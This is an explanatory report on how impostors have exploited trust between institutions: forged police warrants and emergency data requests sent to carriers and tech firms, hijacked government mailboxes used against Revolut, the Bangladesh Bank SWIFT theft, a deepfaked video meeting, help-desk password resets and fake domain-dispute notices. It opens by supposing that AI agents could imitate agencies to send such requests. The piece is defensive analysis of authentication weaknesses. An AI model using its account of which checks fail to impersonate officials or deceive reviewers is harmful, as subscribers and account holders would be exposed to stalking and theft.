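# How AI agents could exploit trust between institutions, and how to authenticate their requests

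## How does one institution decide that another's request is genuine?

Institutions act on each other's requests every day. A phone company gives a police officer the name behind a number, a bank pays a supplier whose account details have changed, and a registrar (a company that sells and manages internet domain names) freezes a domain. A *trust channel* is a route for such requests on which the recipient usually accepts them without verifying them from scratch. Impostors exploit these channels by posing as the institution that normally makes the requests.

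AI agents have made this worry more serious. An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as email, web browsers or telephone lines. An agent could in principle study an agency, imitate its writing style and answer follow-up questions. Institutions may also come to use agents to send or review genuine requests. How much this matters depends on how recipients check requests now. Police requests for phone records are a useful example because US carriers publish figures on them and the carriers' lawyers have described the procedure to the Senate.

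### An ordinary request

A detective in a county sheriff's office who is investigating a burglary may have a telephone number but no name. To get the name, the detective needs a subpoena, a written legal demand for records. Verizon's *United States Transparency Report* (2026) explains that under federal law and the law of many states, a prosecutor or police official can issue a subpoena for evidence relevant to an investigation without a judge's approval. The subpoena then goes to the phone company's legal response team, and it usually contains a number and little else. T-Mobile's general counsel told senators in *Mark Nelson Testimony* (2026) that the overwhelming majority of police demands identify nobody by name, and that carriers "lack insight into the underlying investigations".

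A reviewer at the company examines the document. *Testimony of David R. McAtee II* (McAtee, 2026) describes how AT&T's reviewers check a federal grand jury subpoena. They confirm that the issuing agency has subpoena power, that the document is complete and has all the required signatures, and that it asks only for what AT&T must provide by law. If the detective's subpoena passes checks like these, the reviewer looks up the number and sends back a name and address. About half of the subpoenas Verizon receives seek this kind of subscriber information, and roughly 73% concern a single telephone number or other identifier.

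Apple, for example, sends its answer to the requesting officer's official email address (*Legal Process Guidelines*, 2025). Police who obtain records this way do not have to notify the customer (18 U.S.C. § 2703, *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*).

Reviewers handle a large volume of requests. AT&T processes more than 1,000 legal demands a day. T-Mobile's *Transparency Report for 2025* (2026) gives a total of 577,245 for the year. In *Testimony of Chris Miller*, Verizon's consumer counsel, Miller (2026), said the company receives over 300,000 legal demands and urgent inquiries a year, some of which need an answer in real time.

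Phone companies also turn away many requests. AT&T rejects or does not answer all or part of about a third of the requests it receives, while Verizon released nothing for about 7% of subpoenas in the first half of 2026, though the companies probably count differently. Verizon says it turns requests away because police used the wrong kind of legal document, the number belongs to another carrier, or it does not hold the records. It does not list doubt about the sender as a reason, so the refusal rates are weak evidence of how many forgeries reviewers catch.

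### Subpoenas, warrants and emergencies

Under 18 U.S.C. 2702 (reproduced by FindLaw), a company that offers communication services to the public in the US may not knowingly give a customer's records to the government, or the contents of the customer's messages to anyone, unless an exception applies. Subpoenas and warrants are exceptions that compel the company to act. A subpoena covers the records listed in section 2703: name, address, call records, length of service, telephone number or other identifier, and means of payment. For location history or stored text messages, police generally need a search warrant, which a judge grants if they show probable cause that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. Police can also seek a court order, which is harder to get than a subpoena but easier than a warrant. They must offer specific facts showing that the records are relevant and material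 to a criminal investigation.

An *emergency data request* (EDR) is a police request for user data without a court order, on the ground that someone faces imminent death or serious injury. Typical cases are kidnappings, suicide threats and searches for missing children. Section 2702 permits but does not require a provider to give a governmental entity records, and even the contents of messages, if the provider believes "in good faith" that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury calls for immediate disclosure. Apple's guidelines likewise describe the company as "permitted, but not required" to respond.

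| | Who approves it | What it can open | Must the provider comply? | Received by Verizon, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | A prosecutor or police official, often without a judge | Name, address, call and payment records | Yes, if valid | 93,805 |
| Warrant | A judge, on probable cause | Location history, stored messages, and what a subpoena reaches | Yes, if valid | 31,254 |
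| Emergency data request | Nobody outside the police; an officer certifies the danger in writing | Subscriber details, location, call records, stored messages | No | 35,001 |

With an emergency request, an officer can use a written statement to obtain data that would otherwise require a judge's signature. The legal test concerns what the provider believes, so a company that honestly accepts a false story still meets it.

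Providers are free to refuse emergency requests, but how often they do so is hard to establish. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* records ten emergency requests in the second half of 2025, and the company disclosed data for one. With so few requests, it had time to consider each one. Verizon received an emergency request about every seven and a half minutes, and its figures suggest that it seldom refuses. The company publishes no refusal rate for emergencies, but it refused 7% of subpoenas and 14% of warrants and general orders, or about 11,400 demands. Its overall refusal rate of 6% implies a total of only about 10,400. Rounding explains the mismatch, but these figures leave almost no room for refused emergencies. Refusing so few would be reasonable if nearly all the requests were genuine, which they may well be, but a false request that reached the reviewer in good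 order would probably have succeeded.

### Four questions

To know that a request is genuine, a recipient must confirm who sent it, whether the sender is allowed to ask for it, whether the document is unaltered, and whether the stated reason is true. Confirming one of these does not confirm the others. For example, an officer writing from a real police account may request location data with a subpoena when the law requires a warrant, and a real subpoena may come from someone with no authority to send it.

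*Authentication* is establishing who sent a request. In practice the evidence is often an email address. Apple accepts legal documents by email if they come from the requesting agency's official address, and Krebs on Security (2022), a security news site, reported that technology companies typically grant requests when the paperwork is in order and the message appears to come from a real police domain. But an address is weak evidence of who sent a message. An impostor can forge the sender line or register a *lookalike domain*, an internet domain that resembles a real institution's. In an *account takeover*, the impostor uses stolen or bought access to send the request from the institution's own account, so the address is correct.

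A familiar address does not help answer the other three questions: whether this officer is entitled to this customer's records, whether the attached subpoena is the one the prosecutor signed, and whether a child is really missing.

*Authorisation* is establishing that the sender is entitled to make this particular request. Carriers put most of their effort into this. Two of the three checks McAtee described, on the agency's subpoena power and the scope of the demand, are authorisation checks. Both examine the text of the document, so a forger who knows the law can write one that passes.

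To tell whether a document is unaltered, reviewers need its *provenance*, a checkable record of where it came from and whether anyone has changed it. They mostly lack such a record and judge by appearance. Apple asks for the complete legal document as an uneditable PDF, to help ensure that it has the form the issuing authority approved. This discourages tampering along the way, but someone can still forge or alter a document before saving it as a PDF. A *digital signature* is much stronger evidence, though its value depends on who holds the keys. It is a code computed from the document with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if someone has changed the document since it was signed.

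A company rarely has to judge whether the reason for a subpoena is true, because prosecutors need not give a reason and typically do not. Miller said that Verizon historically did not inquire into the substance of investigations. But in an emergency request, the reason is the entire legal basis for disclosure, so the reviewer has to judge from an officer's description whether a kidnapping or suicide threat is real.

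A recipient who doubts a request can use *out-of-band confirmation*, checking it over a second channel that the sender does not control. Apple reserves the right to ask a supervisor to confirm that an emergency request was legitimate, but the officer who submits the form supplies the supervisor's contact details. If Apple relies on those details alone, an impostor can fake the confirmation too.

### Why the checks are weak

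A reviewer at a national carrier cannot be familiar with every police agency in the United States. *Census of State and Local Law Enforcement Agencies, 2018* (Gardner and Scott, 2022) counted 17,541 state and local agencies that employed at least the equivalent of one full-time officer, including 11,824 local police departments, 3,051 sheriffs' offices, 1,753 agencies with a special jurisdiction, 647 constables' and marshals' offices and 217 tribal police forces. Texas alone has 1,935. With federal agencies, the usual figure is about 18,000 (Banks, Hendrix and colleagues, 2016, *National Sources of Law Enforcement Employment Data*). Of the state and local agencies, 7,055, or 40%, have fewer than ten officers, and an agency that small may have nobody at a desk at night to confirm that a colleague sent a request.

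These agencies do not share an internet domain either. The federal government reserves .gov for public bodies and offers it free to state and local governments. *Continued Adoption of DotGov Domain is Essential* (2024), a paper from NASCIO, the association of state chief information officers, reports that fewer than 10% of local governments used .gov nearly twenty years after it became available to them. The federal cybersecurity agency CISA urges the rest to switch, partly because criminals create fake government websites and email addresses. In Ohio, 58 local governments applied to the state in 2024 for help with the move, according to CyberOhio (2026), the state's cybersecurity office, which warns that other domains are likely targets for spoofing.

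Police forces seem less likely than other local government bodies to have their own domain name. *Security of Alerting Authorities in the WWW* (2020) studied bodies that issue public emergency alerts and found that 164 of 669 public safety organisations, about a quarter, had their own domain name, compared with over 90% of governmental bodies such as state and local governments. One California sheriff's office used its own .org domain, while an Arizona one had a page on its county's website. Organisations that issue alerts are not a random sample of police forces, but a reviewer still has no general rule for telling a sheriff's real domain from an invented one.

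A directory of authorized requesters would help, but Mark Rasch, a former federal prosecutor, told Krebs on Security that "there's no validated master list of people who are authorized to make that demand", and that any such list would change all the time. In the same article, the computer security specialist Nicholas Weaver suggested that the FBI would have to vouch for the identity of every state and local officer, but doubted that even the FBI could vet a request from a tiny department in real time.

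Requests from foreign police add to the difficulty. T-Mobile received only 62 requests from abroad in 2025, but they came from 16 countries, among them Ethiopia, Peru and South Korea. A company with customers worldwide deals with many more forces and legal systems. Apple's *Legal Process Guidelines* for agencies outside the United States direct foreign police to regional mailboxes and again ask for an official email address. Apple answers emergency requests from around the world at all hours. When it last described its law enforcement programme, it was still launching a portal for authenticated officers.

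The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024), a notice to private companies, warns that criminals use urgency to cut short the analysis a request needs. The bureau tells reviewers to look for doctored signatures and logos and to check that the legal codes fit the country the request claims to come from. It recommends contacting the sender and the originating authority if they become suspicious. This advice is sensible against careless forgeries, but a careful one may never arouse the suspicion that would prompt a reviewer to contact anyone.

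The decision depends partly on who bears the consequences of a mistake, which can be a *false acceptance* (letting a fake request through) or a *false rejection* (turning a genuine one away). For subpoenas, the law encourages acceptance. A company that defies a valid one risks contempt and fines, and McAtee knew of a case in which the fine doubled with each further day of refusal. Section 2703 also bars lawsuits against providers for disclosures made in accordance with a subpoena, warrant or statutory authorisation.

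A provider faces no legal penalty for refusing an emergency request, but someone may die if the emergency is real. If the provider accepts a fake request, a stranger gets the home address or location of a subscriber who had no part in the exchange. Apple tells customers about an emergency disclosure after 90 days, with exceptions, which is late for anyone in danger. Public reporting is also limited. Section 2702 requires the Attorney General to report to Congress each year on emergency disclosures to the Justice Department, but not on disclosures to local police.

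Members of Congress now get more protection than other subscribers. After senators objected that carriers had given lawmakers' phone records to a special counsel, Verizon committed to contacting investigators before producing a member's records, to verify that they meant to request that number. This is meant to catch cases where investigators don't realize a number belongs to a lawmaker, not to detect forgeries. But Verizon would still be confirming the request with the agency that sent it, and it announced this as a new practice.

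## How have impostors obtained user data with fake police requests?

Since 2021, impostors posing as police or other officials have obtained user data from phone companies, technology firms and a bank. Some sent their requests from ordinary email accounts with no link to any police force, and others used lookalike domains. Several used real police or government accounts that had been taken over. A corrupt or pressured insider may also have let an impostor use an official account, but the only evidence so far is one allegation.

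### An unofficial address: Verizon, 2023

In the late summer of 2023, Robert Glauner of Albuquerque met a woman from North Carolina online. She soon broke off contact, but he kept messaging her, and in September she changed her phone number on police advice. Glauner then posed as a detective to try to get the new number from Verizon.

In her lawsuit against the company, which Hanrahan and Donovan reported on in *Knife, rope and the intent to kill*, the woman alleges that Glauner emailed the team that handles police requests and signed as a homicide detective in Cary, near Raleigh. He allegedly wrote that the subscriber had been at the scene of a killing, asked for her name, number, call records, locations and text messages, and attached a search warrant with a judge's forged signature. She says he phoned later that day to hurry the team, claiming that the suspect was about to flee to Puerto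 Rico.

It is unclear what Verizon's reviewer checked, but the request had three visible faults. 404 Media's *Verizon Gave Her Data to a Stalker* reports that Glauner wrote from a ProtonMail account, which anyone can open, and used the name of an officer who did not work for the department. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, added that the request lacked a form that the state requires with search warrants.

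On 5 October Verizon sent him the woman's new number and phone records that included her full name and address. When he rang some days later to ask how to read the records, an employee explained them, although a real homicide detective would be unlikely to need the help. He then sent another warrant for the new number, in the name of a second fictitious detective, asking for her texts, pictures and GPS location.

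Glauner's documents were fake search warrants, though news reports often discuss the case alongside emergency data requests. A warrant should be the hardest police document to abuse because a judge has to approve it, but Verizon relied on a signature on an email attachment. A call to the judge's court would have exposed the forgery, but the company was handling a very large number of police demands. It received more than 127,000 in the second half of 2023 and provided records in response to about 90% of them, according to a 2024 article by Krebs on Security.

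Glauner used the records to call and text the woman's family, friends and workplace. He also tried to exploit a second trust channel by asking Raleigh's emergency dispatchers to send officers to check on her at home. On 6 November police arrested him near her home with a knife, rope and illegal drugs. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Albuquerque Man Sentenced for Threatening and Stalking a Raleigh Woman*, he pleaded guilty to eight counts, three of them for fraudulently obtaining phone records, and received 65 months in prison. The woman had to leave her home. In the aftermath, a Verizon representative texted her, "Whoever this is also victimized us".

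### A lookalike domain: Charter, 2025

Glauner's request should have failed on its sender address alone. A fake emergency request that reached Charter Communications, a US cable and internet company, on 4 September 2025 was harder to spot. *Hackers are pretending to be cops*, an article by Jacobs on the technology site TechSpot, summarises an investigation by the magazine WIRED into the group behind it. The request arrived in Charter's legal response inbox, apparently from a police officer in Florida. Within minutes, the company sent back the name, home address, phone numbers and email address of a video game player in New York.

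The officer was a real person, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Hackers found a way to get Apple, Amazon, and other tech giants*, another summary of the investigation. The sender belonged to a group that sells "doxing", the exposure of someone's private details. The group used fake email addresses, and Charter's staff took this one for a police officer's, so it probably used a lookalike domain. A reviewer who searched for the officer's name would have found a real officer, and checking the domain would have been little help because American police forces follow no common pattern in naming theirs.

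Apple and Amazon also gave customer data to the group, though few details of what each released are public. The group's files included a video of a phone call in which a tech company employee tried to verify a fake subpoena with the impostors who had sent it.

Much of the rest comes from a member who calls himself Exempt. He told WIRED that the group had made as many as 500 such requests, earned more than $18,000 in August alone, and used fake warrants to obtain text messages and call logs. The group's documents, recordings and screenshots are evidence of an organised operation. The total of 500 is Exempt's own claim, and he has a reason to exaggerate it because he is selling a service.

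### Account takeover: Apple, Meta and Discord, 2021–22

If an impostor sends a request from a real police account, the reviewer can't detect the fraud from the email address. In March 2022, Bloomberg reported that Apple and Meta had given customer data to hackers who sent forged emergency data requests. The report, also published in Claims Journal as *Apple and Meta Gave User Data to Hackers* (2022), relied on three people with knowledge of the matter.

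In mid-2021 the two companies released basic subscriber details, such as a customer's address, phone number and IP address (the number that identifies a connection to the internet). The requests apparently came from the hacked email domains of police forces in several countries, as part of a campaign that began as early as January 2021. Some carried the forged signatures of real or invented officers. One of Bloomberg's sources thought the hackers might have found genuine requests in the police mailboxes and modeled the forgeries on them. If so, a reviewer who compared a forgery with earlier requests from the same force would have found them similar.

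Apple had provided data in response to 93% of the 1,162 emergency requests it received in the second half of 2020, and Meta had provided at least some data in response to 77% of the 21,700 it received in the first half of 2021.

Meta's spokesman said the company had worked with law enforcement on suspected fraudulent requests "in this case", which comes close to confirming the report. Apple responded by citing the supervisor check in its guidelines, but it is unclear whether anyone at Apple used it in 2021.

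Discord, a messaging platform, confirmed that it had fulfilled a forged request. Krebs on Security obtained a copy of the request, which dated from early 2022 and targeted an 18-year-old in Indiana. It asked for the internet address history of Discord accounts tied to the target's phone number, and Discord supplied it. The company said it had checked that the request came from a genuine law enforcement account. The account was genuine, but the check did not show who was using it, and Discord later learned that a hacker controlled it.

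The copy came from a hacker known as KT, who owned Doxbin, a site where people publish others' private details. Discord's statement backs up the central fact, but nothing else supports KT's claim that Discord answers emergency requests in 30 minutes to an hour.

Bloomberg's sources attributed some of the forged requests to hackers affiliated with a group called the Recursion Team. Many of its members carried on under other names, including Lapsus$, an extortion group that broke into Microsoft, Nvidia and other large companies. According to Krebs on Security, the Recursion Team's founder was a 14-year-old in the United Kingdom who advertised a "warrant/subpoena service" on a criminal forum in April 2021. British police detained seven people aged 16 to 21 in connection with Lapsus$ in March 2022, but declined to name them.

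A second Bloomberg report, reprinted in BusinessWorld as *Tech giants duped into giving up clients’ personal data*, cited three people who said that Google, Snap and Twitter had also complied with bogus requests. Google confirmed that it had uncovered a fraudulent request in 2021 but did not say whether it had released any data.

In the same report, four federal law enforcement officials and two industry investigators said that attackers had used data such as names and addresses to harass women and minors, and in some cases to pressure them into producing sexually explicit material. When victims refused, some attackers made false emergency calls that sent armed police to the victims' homes or schools. The officials could not say how often this happened. Companies find it hard to tell that they have been tricked because the requests appear to come from real police agencies.

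### The FBI notice of November 2024

Two years later, criminals were openly selling access to government mailboxes, and the FBI warned companies about it in a notice on 4 November 2024. The FBI had seen an "uptick" in forum posts about fraudulent emergency data requests as of August 2024. It concluded that criminals were probably breaking into government mailboxes, in the United States and abroad, and using them to send such requests to American companies.

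In August 2024, one seller offered .gov accounts, including American ones, along with real stolen subpoenas and guidance on emergency requests. Another claimed in March 2024 to "own" government email accounts from more than 25 countries. Krebs on Security found a seller who made the same claim and listed the countries, including Argentina, Brazil and Vietnam. That seller admitted that some requests fail and promised refunds for those.

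Most of this evidence consists of sellers' advertisements, and the FBI gave no count of successful requests or victims. Other sources give some support to the claim about American accounts. In 2022 KT said it was "near impossible" to get US .gov addresses. But by late 2024 Matt Donahue said he had alerted CISA to compromised .gov addresses more than a dozen times in nine months, and that the agency had not known about them. Donahue is a former FBI agent who founded Kodex, a company that screens police requests for technology firms. His business benefits from concern about fake requests, but his account is specific and CISA could have contradicted it. Moving police to .gov addresses would therefore help a reviewer recognise a police domain, but it would not prove that an officer sent the request.

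The notice also describes a fake request that PayPal refused. A criminal posted photographs of it in March 2024. The sender cited a child trafficking investigation, included a case number and a legal code, and claimed to be making the request under a mutual legal assistance treaty, an agreement by which countries help each other gather evidence. The FBI did not give PayPal's reason for refusing, but treaty requests normally pass between governments, so it is unusual for a company to receive one directly.

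The FBI added that criminals on these forums also use "emergency data request" to mean subpoenas and treaty requests. Their boasts about emergency requests may therefore describe forged subpoenas, and the good-faith rule for emergencies is no defence against those.

### Account takeover again: Revolut, 2026

The largest known release of documents came in September 2026. Revolut, a British financial technology company with more than 80 million customers, told some of them that it had handed their data to someone posing as a government agency. The data went well beyond the subscriber details that Apple and Meta had released. Martin (2026), in *Revolut handed customer data to fraudsters using government email account*, lists the contents from the notices that customers shared:

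- birth dates, postal and email addresses, and phone numbers
- copies of passports and driving licences, and the selfies customers had taken to verify their identity
- bank statements, account numbers and withdrawal records
- transaction histories, including Bitcoin activity.

The requests came from an unauthorised account on a genuine government domain, according to the notice quoted in International Cyber Digest's *Revolut gave away customers' data* (2026). They carried valid domain authentication, which is technical evidence that a message came from the domain in its sender line. Revolut believed they were authentic and complied. "Unauthorised account" could mean that the impostors took over an official's mailbox or that they created a new one, but either way they were writing from inside a government email system.

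Revolut did not name the agency, but Il Post's *La truffa a Revolut è stata fatta con un indirizzo della prefettura* (2026) reported that the criminals posed as investigators and used an address of the prefecture of Reggio Calabria, the Interior Ministry's office in that province. A group calling itself iamnotavillain took responsibility. It claimed to have got into the ministry's certified email system, according to Sky TG24's *Revolut, aperta inchiesta. Hacker* (2026). In Italy certified email has the legal standing of registered post, which would have given a reviewer further reason to trust a request sent that way.

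Martin calls the messages emergency data requests, while Revolut's statement describes them only as "fraudulent requests for information". The group says it exchanged messages with the bank for several months, according to The Irish Times' *Hackers say they breached Italian state email to target Revolut 'crypto whales'* (2026), and Italian cybercrime police also say the requests spanned several months. Urgency alone therefore probably doesn't explain the failure, because Revolut had time to contact the prefecture by another route.

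The pattern of the requests might have raised questions too. *Revolut hackers demand €2.1m as Italian authorities get into action* (Kitson, 2026) reports that about 680 European customers had their data exposed. Twelve of them were Irish, and many of the targets appear to have been wealthy people in the cryptocurrency business. Police in Calabria might well have an interest in one or two such customers, but hundreds across several countries would be an unusual caseload for a provincial office. A reviewer who handled each request separately could have missed this, and it is not clear whether anyone at Revolut looked at the requests together.

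The group demanded $3 million in Monero, a hard-to-trace cryptocurrency, and threatened to sell the files to other criminals if Revolut did not pay within 24 hours. Revolut declined to comment on any extortion attempt. The group is the only source for its claim to hold 147 gigabytes of data, but one customer whose data it posted as proof did not dispute that the data was genuine. Having their names, addresses and holdings exposed together also puts customers at risk of burglary or worse.

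Revolut says it blocked the address as soon as it detected the fraud and alerted the agency and its regulators. Prosecutors in Reggio Calabria opened an inquiry, with help from Italy's national anti-mafia and counter-terrorism directorate. The Italian data protection authority began inspecting other banks for similar weaknesses. In September investigators were still trying to find out how the hackers had got access and whether they had used other government bodies in the same way.

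### An insider

Hackers might also persuade an official to lend an account. According to The National CIO Review's *Hackers Masquerading as Cops Exploit Loophole in Big Tech Data Requests*, which draws on the WIRED investigation, hackers contacted officers whose personal data had been exposed in earlier attacks. One officer allegedly considered letting them use his official account in return for a share of the profits and the removal of his details from a doxing site. There is no public evidence that he went ahead or that a company released data as a result.

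A police officer who sent a fake request would pass more checks than a hacker would. The officer's account, name and badge number would all be real, and if a reviewer called to confirm the request, the officer would say it was genuine. To detect the fraud, the company would have to ask someone else in the department, such as a supervisor with access to the case file.

### Which check failed

| Case | Route | Data released | Check that failed |
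|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon, 2023 | Unofficial address | Name, address, new number, phone logs | Basic authentication: the address, the officer and the paperwork were all wrong |
| Charter, 2025 | Lookalike domain (probable) | Name, home address, phone numbers, email address | Recognising the real police domain |
| Apple and Amazon, 2025 | Fake addresses, probably lookalike domains | Customer data, few details public | Spotting forged documents; at one tech firm, a phone call that reached the impostors |
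| Apple and Meta, 2021 | Account takeover | Address, phone number, IP address | Trust in a police domain; some forged signatures also passed |
| Discord, 2022 | Account takeover | Internet address history | The account check passed because the account was real |
| Revolut, 2026 | Account takeover | Identity documents, selfies, bank and Bitcoin records | Domain authentication passed because the domain was real |
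| Officer approached by hackers | Insider (alleged) | None known | Not tested |

Verizon could have stopped its impostor by applying rules that other companies already had, such as Apple's requirement that requests come from an official address. Discord and Revolut did check the sender and correctly found that the account was genuine, but they treated this as proof that the request was genuine too. Nothing in their statements suggests that either company contacted the agency another way before releasing the data.

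The list of cases is almost certainly incomplete. Several became public because the impostors revealed them. KT passed on the Discord request, Exempt talked to WIRED, and the Revolut hackers advertised the stolen data to get a ransom. Impostors who use the data quietly have no reason to talk, and companies don't report fake requests that they believe came from the police.

None of these impostors needed AI. Glauner wrote his own warrants and made his own phone calls, and teenagers ran much of the 2021 campaign. Hackers could easily forge documents by copying real ones. Weaver, the security specialist, told Krebs on Security in 2022 that sending a fake emergency request "is not a matter of skill. It's one of will." He thought such requests were not more common mainly because most criminals considered them too risky.

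## Which other institutions act on each other's word?

Impostors can also use fake police requests to try to steal money. Matt Donahue, the founder of Kodex, told Krebs on Security that some prospective customers feared fake orders to freeze funds in particular accounts. He said a scammer might first request a freeze, which doesn't require the company to share any information, then return days or weeks later and ask it to move the funds to a wallet supposedly controlled by the government. By then the company has already dealt with the "investigator" and is more inclined to comply.

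Finance departments, help desks, domain registrars and emergency dispatchers also act on messages they cannot easily verify, and impostors have deceived all four kinds of institution.

### Changed bank details

In *business email compromise*, a criminal poses by email as someone whose payment instructions the victim would normally follow, such as a supplier, an executive or a lawyer. The criminal writes from a lookalike domain or a hijacked mailbox, and often asks the victim to pay a real debt into a new bank account. The victim's bank then receives a transfer order from its genuine customer. Banks traditionally did not compare the payee's name with the name on the receiving account, though some now do.

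The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 24,768 complaints of business email compromise, with losses of $3.05 billion, up from $2.77 billion in 2024 and $2.95 billion in 2023. The average loss in 2025 was about $123,000, roughly six times the average for all internet crime complaints to the bureau. These totals exclude unreported cases.

Most of the losses went by wire transfer, according to the news site CyberScoop, and a bank can sometimes stop a wire after sending it. An FBI team that asks banks to freeze stolen funds took on 3,900 fraud cases of all kinds in 2025 and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion involved, or 58%. That rate is a poor guide to how the average victim fares, because the team depends on people reporting the fraud while banks can still freeze the money.

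Catching a fraudulent transfer can also depend on luck. In April 2025 a city government office in Oregon wired more than $6 million to a fraudster's account. A month earlier, an older home buyer in Missouri had reported a fraudulent transfer to the same account, and the FBI had asked the receiving bank to freeze it. When the Oregon money arrived, that bank asked the city's bank to confirm the instructions, and the city's bank recalled the wire.

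### Bangladesh Bank, 2016

On 4 February 2016, hackers who had broken into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank sent 35 payment orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which held some of the country's reserves. The orders totaled nearly $1 billion and went over SWIFT, the network that banks use to send each other payment instructions.

The New York Fed's *Statement on Media Reports About Bangladesh* (2016) described the instructions as "fully authenticated" by SWIFT. They came through Bangladesh Bank's own connection, so this was an account takeover like the ones that deceived Discord and Revolut. According to Dark Reading, the Fed's lawyer, Thomas Baxter, told a member of Congress that the Fed relied on SWIFT's verification and had no measures of its own designed to protect customers from unauthorised transfers.

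The Fed did check the orders for other problems. Bentley (2016), in *The New York Fed Came This Close to Stopping the $81 Million*, reports that it first rejected all 35 for bad formatting. When the hackers resent them, the Fed paid five and stopped 30. It screened mainly for money laundering and sanctions breaches, and one of these checks caught the theft by accident. According to BusinessLIVE's *How New York Fed fumbled over the Bangladesh Bank cyber heist* (2016), the address of the receiving bank in the Philippines contained the word "Jupiter", which was also the name of a shipping company under US sanctions against Iran. The match led the Fed to examine the orders more closely.

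The five payments came to $101 million. A bank in Sri Lanka returned $20 million after noticing a spelling mistake in the recipient's name, but the other $81 million reached the Philippines. The Fed sent Bangladesh Bank two messages that day about "doubtful" instructions. Financial Advisor's *New York Fed Had Major Lapse in Theft, Bangladesh Says* explains that Bangladesh Bank had few staff working over its Friday and Saturday weekend and took two days to detect the fraud, partly because of a printer error. The Fed had also sent its questions over SWIFT, the channel the hackers were using, so they could not serve as out-of-band confirmation.

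The thieves did not get the money until 9 February, according to The Daily Star, a Bangladeshi newspaper. A phone call to the right official could have stopped the theft in the five days before that. The Fed held that account holders are responsible for reviewing notices of their payments.

Most of the money went through casinos and was never recovered. The Philippines returned $15 million. About $66 million was still missing in November 2026, when investigators in Dhaka missed their deadline for a report on the case for the hundredth time, according to the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24.com (2026). US prosecutors blame North Korea. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* announced charges against the programmer Park Jin Hyok over a conspiracy that included the theft.

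After the theft, the Fed agreed not to pay orders from Dhaka until it had phoned one of two or three officials whose voice samples it held. Hackers who controlled only the central bank's computers would have struggled to pass that check, although voice cloning now makes a matching voice weaker evidence. Fortune (2016) reported that within months the Fed wanted to drop the calls because they delayed genuine transfers.

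### Arup's video meeting, 2024

In January 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in the UK, asking for a confidential transaction. Hong Kong police said the employee suspected a scam at first, but then joined a video meeting with the finance chief and several colleagues, all of whom were fake. The employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about $25 million) to five local bank accounts, and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

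The employee had doubted the first message, and the meeting seemed to settle the matter. But the senders had also arranged the meeting, so it could not confirm their message. The tech company employee who phoned the impostors to verify their subpoena made the same mistake. Police believed that the fraudsters had made the video in advance from public footage of the executives and that they barely interacted with the employee. The employee might have exposed them by asking a question that only the real finance chief could answer, or by calling a number in the company directory.

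### Help desks that reset passwords

Employees call a help desk when they forget a password or lose the phone they use to log in. Many companies pay an outside firm to run it, so the person who answers may never have spoken to the caller before. That person also has a reason to be quick, because the caller usually can't work until the problem is fixed.

Clorox, the American cleaning products company, hired the IT company Cognizant to run its help desk. In a lawsuit filed in California in July 2025, Clorox alleges that a hacker phoned the desk in August 2023, posed as an employee and asked for a new password. According to transcripts in the complaint, the help desk worker provided one without asking anything to confirm the caller's identity. The complaint says that help desk workers also reset the caller's multi-factor authentication, the second proof of identity required at login, and that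 the hacker then did the same while posing as an IT security employee.

Clorox puts its losses at about $380 million, mostly from business lost while it could not process orders normally. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, which it performed reasonably, and that Clorox's own security was inept. The transcripts are strong evidence that the help-desk agents skipped the identity check, but a company whose defences collapse after one or two password resets also has other weaknesses.

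Marks & Spencer, a British retailer, suffered a similar attack in April 2025. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee in July that the attackers had got in through "sophisticated impersonation" and that a third party was involved. The intruders stole customers' personal data, and the company stopped taking online orders for about six weeks. It estimated the lost operating profit at around £300 million, before insurance and other savings.

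Press reports linked the break-in to the help desk run by Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian IT company. Tata said its systems and users had not been compromised. That does not rule out the help desk as the way in, because a help desk worker can reset a password for an impostor without anyone breaching the help desk's systems. Marks & Spencer has published much less than Clorox about what the callers said and what the help desk staff checked.

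### Notices of domain disputes

The Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy (UDRP) lets a trademark owner challenge the registration of a domain without going to court. A few approved bodies handle these cases, including the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, and the Forum, an American arbitration organisation. When one of them receives a complaint, it asks the registrar to identify the domain's owner and to lock the domain so the owner cannot transfer it. The complainant then gets the owner's details. In one case (WIPO, 2026), WIPO sent the complainant the contact information that the registrar had disclosed for someone using the alias "The Professor".

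On 23 March 2026 the registrar name.com received a notice of this kind about a two-letter .com domain, a type that can be very valuable. It locked the domain and sent the owner's registration details to the sender. According to Domain Name Wire's *Name.com provides registrant data to UDRP imposter* (2026), the owner had heard nothing from any dispute body and consulted the lawyer John Berryhill, who searched for the case at WIPO, the Forum and the Czech Arbitration Court and found none. The registrar would not tell the owner which body had supposedly sent the notice, but later found that it had not come from a valid address of that body.

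The lock was easy to undo, unlike the disclosure of the owner's details. Domain Name Wire points out that those details could help someone steal the domain, though the sender may only have wanted to make an offer for it. Nobody has established the sender's motive.

A little over a month later, Network Solutions, another registrar, received a fake notice in the Forum's name. cctld.ru's *Domain registrars targeted by fraudulent messages impersonating UDRP providers* reports that Network Solutions knew of the earlier case, so it told the owner before locking anything. The owner also asked Berryhill, who confirmed that the Forum had no such complaint.

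Telling the owner worked, but when a notice is genuine, the UDRP's rules bar the registrar from doing so until it has locked the domain. The registrar has two business days to lock the domain and hand over the owner's details. The ban on telling the owner is meant to stop owners from moving a disputed domain out of reach. Asking the Forum directly, through its published contact details, would have exposed the fake without breaking this rule. Fake legal orders pose a similar risk, and one led to Kodex's own domain being frozen.

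### False emergency calls

*Swatting* is making a false report of a violent emergency so that armed police go to someone's home. The caller is usually a private person, but the report passes from one public body to another, and officers at the scene act on what a dispatcher told them.

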